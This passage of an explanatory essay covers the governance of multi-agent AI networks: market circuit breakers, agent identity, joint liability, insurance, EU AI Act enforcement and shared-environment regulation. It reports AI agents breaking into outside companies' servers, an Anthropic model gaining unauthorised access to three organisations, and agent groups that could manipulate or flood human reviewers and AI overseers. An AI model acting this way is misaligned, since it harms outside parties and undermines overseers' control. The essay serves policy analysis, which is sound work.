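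Human reviewers are another weakness, because a highly capable group of agents could manipulate them or send more requests than they can check. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore start with small markets for well-defined tasks to learn which designs work.

Circuit breakers deal with trouble that no single agent has caused. In an example from Reid and colleagues, one seller cuts its price slightly and a huge number of shopping agents switch to it at once. The seller raises its price in response, so the agents move to the next-cheapest seller, and the cycle repeats. A market operator could first slow the fastest agents, then pause one part of the market and, as a last resort, stop everything except essential services. Trading would fully resume only after investigators had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

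This works inside one market. But if trouble spreads through several marketplaces and directories, no operator can stop it alone. Reid and colleagues find it unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everyone else's business, so an operator that fears a lawsuit will probably wait too long to act.

### Identity tied to a legal owner

In the market that Tomašev and colleagues describe, every agent has an entry in a central directory that links it to its owner's verified legal identity. The agent signs its messages with a private cryptographic key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key in the directory. A seller could then confirm that an order for a bearing came from an agent belonging to the repair firm.

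Parts of this already work. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase for a cardholder. Visa and Stripe have introduced similar services. Reid and colleagues say that technical standards for digital credentials are also mature, but that no widely trusted body issues credentials to agents. They compare this gap to the one that Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free certificates automatically.

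Cancelling a credential is also difficult, because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check it. Current systems avoid this problem by making credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for an agent that runs for months.

A directory identifies only the agents that use it honestly. It would have helped Hugging Face in July only if the company had been able to tell agents from people and had refused all unregistered agents. Identifying agents is therefore more useful for settling disputes between known firms than for stopping a group that is trying to hide.

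### Who pays for joint harm

Even when every owner is known, it may be unclear which of them should pay. Suppose the new bearing fails and the pump floods a neighbour's home, causing €90,000 of damage. The image model correctly reported that the photograph showed no crack. The supplier's agent sent a substitute part within the published tolerance, and the repair firm's orchestrator accepted it. Each step was reasonable, but together they caused the flood. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, and conclude that such an outcome can be attributed only to the participating agents as a group.

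Tomašev and colleagues think the problem is solvable because company law already deals with a similar one. When many employees contribute to a harm, the company can be liable as a single legal entity. The comparison fits a stable group with a common budget better than it fits the flood, where the three firms have no joint bank account or management and their agents may have worked together for only a few seconds. A court would first have to decide who belonged to the group.

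Another approach is to hold the firms jointly liable, so that the neighbour can claim the full amount from any of them. Say each of three firms has a fair share of €30,000 and one is bankrupt. The neighbour would recover only €60,000 under separate liability but all €90,000 under joint liability, and the two remaining firms might then pay €45,000 each. Joint liability gives firms a strong reason to check whose agents they deal with, but a careful, solvent firm may have to pay for a careless one that is insolvent.

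The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes this approach for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim full compensation from any one of several liable firms. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. A product that works well alone could therefore count as defective if it interacts harmfully with another.

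Under the directive, a claimant would still have to show that at least one product was defective, although courts can presume this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive also compensates only individuals, for harm such as injury or damage to private property, so the neighbour could use it but a company in Hugging Face's position could not. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

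Tomašev and colleagues also propose that an agent put up a deposit before taking on a high-stakes task. The agent would lose the deposit if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, and the money would go to the injured party or to an insurance pool. But someone could manipulate the overseer too, so it would need its own safeguards and strict tests.

### Why careful agents may lose business

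Tomašev and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom, because agents that skip safety checks can charge less. Insurance could reverse this incentive by making careless owners pay for the risk they create.

Suppose two agents can each do a job for €10. The careful one spends another €2 on checks and has a 0.1% chance of causing €500 of damage to someone else. The careless one skips the checks and has a 1% chance. The fair insurance premium is €0.50 for the careful agent and €5 for the careless one:

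| Arrangement | Careful agent | Careless agent |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | €12.00 | €10.00 |
| Insurer can tell them apart | €12.50 | €15.00 |
| Insurer charges both the average premium | €14.75 | €12.75 |

Insurance makes the careful agent cheaper only if the insurer can tell it apart from the careless one. Otherwise both pay the same premium and the careful agent still costs €2 more. Safety certificates could help insurers tell them apart, but Tomašev and colleagues concede that costs and risks are hard to estimate in advance for complex tasks.

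If 1,000 insured firms use the same base model and a flaw makes it fail everywhere on the same day, the claims could bankrupt the insurer. Insurers would need to ask which model an agent uses and how many of their other customers use it. If they charged more to cover the most common models, they would also encourage firms to use different ones.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act places its main duties for powerful AI on whoever provides a model. If a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it, reduce the risks found, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and may take into account which modalities it handles and which tools it can use.

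This threshold is poorly suited to networks. Connecting finished models takes no training, so a new orchestrator could greatly increase a network's ability without changing any member's training total. Adding up the totals would not help much either. If each of the three systems in the chemistry example from Hammond and colleagues took 10²³ operations to train, the sum would still be about 33 times below the threshold. A tool that only predicts the properties of molecules may not even count as a general-purpose model.

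The Act also has rules for AI systems, which can contain several models, but the strictest rules depend on what the system is for. A company that sells a system for hiring staff, for example, must manage the risks of the whole system and have written agreements with the suppliers of its parts. These rules could reach a network that one company assembles for such a purpose, but designing chemicals is not on the list of high-risk uses. When one firm's agent calls another's over the internet, the network as a whole may have no provider for the rules to bind.

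Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, object that the Act's definition of systemic risk largely ignores how unpredictably failures spread through connected systems. They quote the part about foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights and society, but the full definition also mentions risks that can spread widely from a model to the products built on it, so their criticism is slightly too strong. However, the definition limits systemic risk to risks specific to the abilities of powerful general-purpose models, so a danger from combining several weaker models does not clearly qualify.

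### The first enforcement cases

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The first test of these powers concerns groups of agents. In October 2026, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission's AI Office had asked companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting, says the requests followed the attack on Hugging Face and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary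 disclosures insufficient.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies by early December. Formal cases could open that month or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Some argue that the incidents are covered by its exemption for research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Most of OpenAI's agents in the July incident ran on an internal research model, which appears to fit that exemption.

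The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and these agents broke into a real company's servers. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so an accidental escape does not fit it well. The Commission probably has a stronger case over any agents that ran on a model already on sale.

The outcome matters for networks because a developer may run its largest groups of agents during training and tests. If the exemption applies, the Act may not cover such a group until after the developer releases the model, and the group could harm outsiders before then. Even a clear win for the Commission would not resolve the question of mixed networks, because each case concerns one company's own models.

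### The United States and international work

US federal work on agents has so far produced mainly voluntary standards. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry standards, open protocols and research into agents' security and identity. The institute's cybersecurity centre also proposed a project on applying existing identity standards to agents in businesses. If firms adopt them, common standards would make it easier for two firms to check who owns an agent and what it is allowed to do.

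California's SB 53 is binding. Like the EU's Act, it covers models according to the computation used to train them, so it has the same difficulty with combinations of smaller models. It is more useful for incidents like the one in July, because it requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risk from using their models internally and send summaries to the state.

The international work that directly addresses agent networks is mostly expert reports. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which has Chinese and European contributors, defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no computing threshold. Its definition includes systems of several agents that work together, so it could cover a network that the EU's threshold misses. Such a definition is harder to enforce, though, because someone must first measure the network's abilities.

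The conference's experts want each party's responsibility to depend on its actual control over models, permissions and applications. In the flood example, the supplier would be responsible for choosing the part and the repair firm for accepting it. The experts also want countries to share incident reports and practise joint responses. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report's recommendations are not binding, because it does not represent any government's position.

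### Governing the shared environment

If rules for models miss dangerous combinations, governments could instead regulate the environment that agents share, which includes marketplaces, tool directories, payment services and shared storage. Bariach and Law argued for this in the magazine *Noema* in November 2026. The operator of any of these services can set conditions for every agent that uses it, regardless of who made the agent or how little computing its training took.

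A directory, for instance, could require publishers to sign their tools and could withdraw any tool found to be malicious. Without such a rule, an attacker who alters one popular tool can reach agents at dozens of firms that have no dealings with one another. Responsibility for tools is also becoming harder to trace. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK's AI Security Institute that found signs of AI authorship in 6% of MCP servers in early 2025 and 62% a year later.

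Kolt and colleagues offer a reason to act before the evidence is complete. In a connected system, harm can grow exponentially during a delay, while the cost of a safeguard usually rises at a steady rate. If a fault spreads to twice as many systems each day, a regulator who waits five days faces 32 times as many failures. A safeguard that costs €1 million a day would cost €5 million over the same period.

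Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators should reserve early action for risks that could spread fast, and should consider how closely a system is connected to others. They are answering the usual objection that early rules sacrifice a technology's benefits to prevent harms that may never happen. By their test, a public tool directory that thousands of firms use should get rules sooner than a sealed network of ten agents. They leave the exact thresholds to future work, and without those a regulator could justify acting early almost anywhere.

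Such rules need an operator who can carry them out. A marketplace has one, but the open internet as a whole does not, and agents restricted by one service can move to another. Agents can also meet in places that nobody built for the purpose, as OpenAI's agents did, and the operator may not realise it.
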